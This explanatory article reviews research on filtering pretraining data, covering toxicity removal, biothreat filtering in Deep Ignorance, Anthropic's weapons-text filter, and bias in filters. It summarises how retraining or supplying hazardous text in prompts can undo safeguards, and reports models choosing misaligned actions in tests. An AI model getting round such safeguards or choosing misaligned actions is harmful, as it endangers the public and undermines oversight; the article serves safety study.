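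Filtering can also make a model less capable even if nobody steers it. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shayne Longpre and others in which removing toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum therefore has good reason to keep some abusive text in the training data.

### Removing text about biological threats

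The opposite approach worked well in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They filtered it in up to two stages:

1. They searched every document for terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed this check and needed no further review.
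2. For the rest, a small classifier judged whether the document was hazardous or merely used some of the same words.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the filtering run took a day and a half on 80 specialized chips, a small expense for an AI company.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 5.0%, because it cleared almost half of the flagged documents.

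To measure hazardous knowledge, the researchers used a public test whose questions are safe proxies for dangerous information. A model could score 46% on the original version by always choosing the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not appear to reduce the models' everyday common sense or their knowledge outside biology.

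Circuit breaking, a safeguard applied after pretraining, scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. It worked about as well as filtering until the researchers retrained the models to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

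This matters most for open-weight models, because their developer can't stop anyone from retraining them. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the original training, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would find good text harder to get than computing power. The dataset and test they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make. They also point out that other attacks might work better than theirs.

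### What happens when the prompt contains the missing information

A filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone gives it the text. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model with a search tool might therefore find what its developer removed, although a person could often find it with the same tool.

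Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using hazardous text supplied in the prompt, so it complements filtering. But no combination of safeguards stopped an attack that both retrained the model and supplied such text in the prompt.

This complicates tests of released models. When biology experts tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. They generally had web search and research tools, according to Anthropic, so their rating does not show how much the model had learned from its training data. Readers could judge that only if Anthropic reported results from the same test without the tools.

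O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats. This did not work better than filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the right answers.

### Anthropic's own filtering experiment

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of examples, with and without the text that a classifier had flagged. The filter reduced the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a reduction of one third:

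(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

They found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding, prose or natural science at that setting, though the mathematics results were noisy. Stricter filters mainly hurt chemistry and biology. The result is of limited value because the unfiltered model barely beat guessing and had little hazardous knowledge to lose. The researchers did not test whether retraining could restore that knowledge, and they don't say whether Anthropic filters its released Claude models this way.

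The experiment also shows why a company should judge a filter by testing the model trained on the filtered data. Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on documents written by language models. The best classifier was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. But when they added a classifier of this kind as a second check on real training data, the filter no longer reduced the model's hazardous score but slightly increased it. They suspect the artificial documents did not resemble real web pages closely enough.

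### Why both results can be true

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation, which they call speculative, for why the 4chan and biology experiments had different results. The 4chan experiment concerned abusive behavior, and a model can insult someone with ordinary words that occur all over the web. Removing 4chan therefore doesn't take away the model's ability to be abusive, and may only make the abuse harder to recognize and suppress. The biology experiments concerned specialized knowledge. A model can't work out a precise scientific fact from general text if the filter has removed the few documents that contain it.

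They found some support for it in another team's models, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Those models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones, and they were vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behavior.

But the 4chan and biology experiments differed in model size, tests and corrections as well as the type of text. A better comparison would be to train four copies of one model, removing toxic text from the first, hazardous science from the second, both from the third and neither from the fourth. Applying the same steering and retraining to all four would then show whether the distinction between behavior and knowledge holds.

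The distinction between toxic and hazardous text is less clear for fraud, which requires both a willingness to deceive and some knowledge of how banks check payments. A company could keep text that helps a model recognize scams and remove detailed instructions for carrying them out, but many documents contain both.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the 4chan or biology experiment on a much larger model and published the results. Biderman told Fortune that such work is rare in public research because of its cost. The effect of scale is hard to guess. A larger model might infer more of the missing science from the remaining text, or it might learn to recognize abuse from the few examples a filter misses.

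### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Another recent experiment supports treating behavior differently from knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested models before any chat training by having them choose between actions, some of them misaligned. The original model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding more text about badly behaved AI raised the rate to 51%. Adding more text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%, far below the rate achieved by filtering out the negative text alone. The benefit extended to questions for which the researchers had written no training documents.

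This doesn't replicate the 4chan experiment, where more examples of bad behavior made the model worse at first but helped once developers corrected it. Here, the extra examples made an uncorrected model worse. In both cases, filtering was not the best way to change how a model behaved.

Chen and colleagues had suggested removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work. If the distinction between behavior and knowledge is right, removing them might keep a model from learning particular tricks but would do less to make it honest. It would also make the model less useful to researchers who study such tricks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the composition of the pretraining data among the things the company changed to improve the model's alignment, but does not describe the change.

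### Whose text the filters remove

A filter can also remove a disproportionate amount of text by or about particular groups. A filter that blocks slurs may delete a news report about racist abuse, a victim's account of that abuse, and a conversation in which people use a slur for themselves without hostility. *RealToxicityPrompts* warned in 2020 that filtering out particular slurs and swearwords can bias a model's training data and behavior, because such a crude rule does not match its designers' intent. O'Brien and colleagues likewise list cultural bias among the known problems of filtering web text.

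The overall share of text removed can hide this. Suppose 2% of a collection comes from a minority community, and a filter removes 30% of that community's text but only 5% of everyone else's. The collection shrinks by only 5.5%, but the community's share of it falls from 2% to about 1.5%. General tests may not detect the loss, since few of their questions depend on that text.

The biology experiments do not show how common this is, because they did not break down the removed text by author or group. A company could find out by having people label random samples of the removed and retained documents by dialect, subject and whether they were harmful. It could then test how well the filtered model recognizes abuse directed at each group. If the filter had removed most discussion of abuse against one group, the model might be worst at recognizing abuse against that group, even though the company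 meant to protect it.

### Why legal permission is a poor guide to safety

A company cannot judge from a source's legal status whether removing it will make a model safer. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* came largely from scientific literature, and some research papers carry open licenses. A company that trained only on openly licensed text, as Comma's developers did, could therefore teach its model hazardous science without breaking its own rule. Conversely, experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that leaving out medical sites that refuse AI crawlers could make a model's health advice a little worse.

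A company has to remove child sexual abuse material regardless of what experiments show about its effects. For most other text, it needs to record whether it has permission to use the text separately from whether the text is hazardous, and to test the effect of removing each kind of hazard.

A company can also keep toxic documents in the training data without treating them as good examples. Li and colleagues tested two methods that label training text as toxic or harmless and then ask the finished model for harmless text. The better method reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the ordinary model trained on C4. Chen and colleagues point out that a model still learns what the labeled text contains, and that a user may be able to extract it. Labeling is therefore better suited to abusive text than to hazardous scientific text.

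Removing hazardous science has its own disadvantage, because it affects every user of the model. Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's safeguards for scientists it has vetted. If it had removed the relevant biology before pretraining, the model would have lacked that knowledge for those scientists too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its models on its own servers could leave the hazardous text out of training, store it in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when working for a trusted user.
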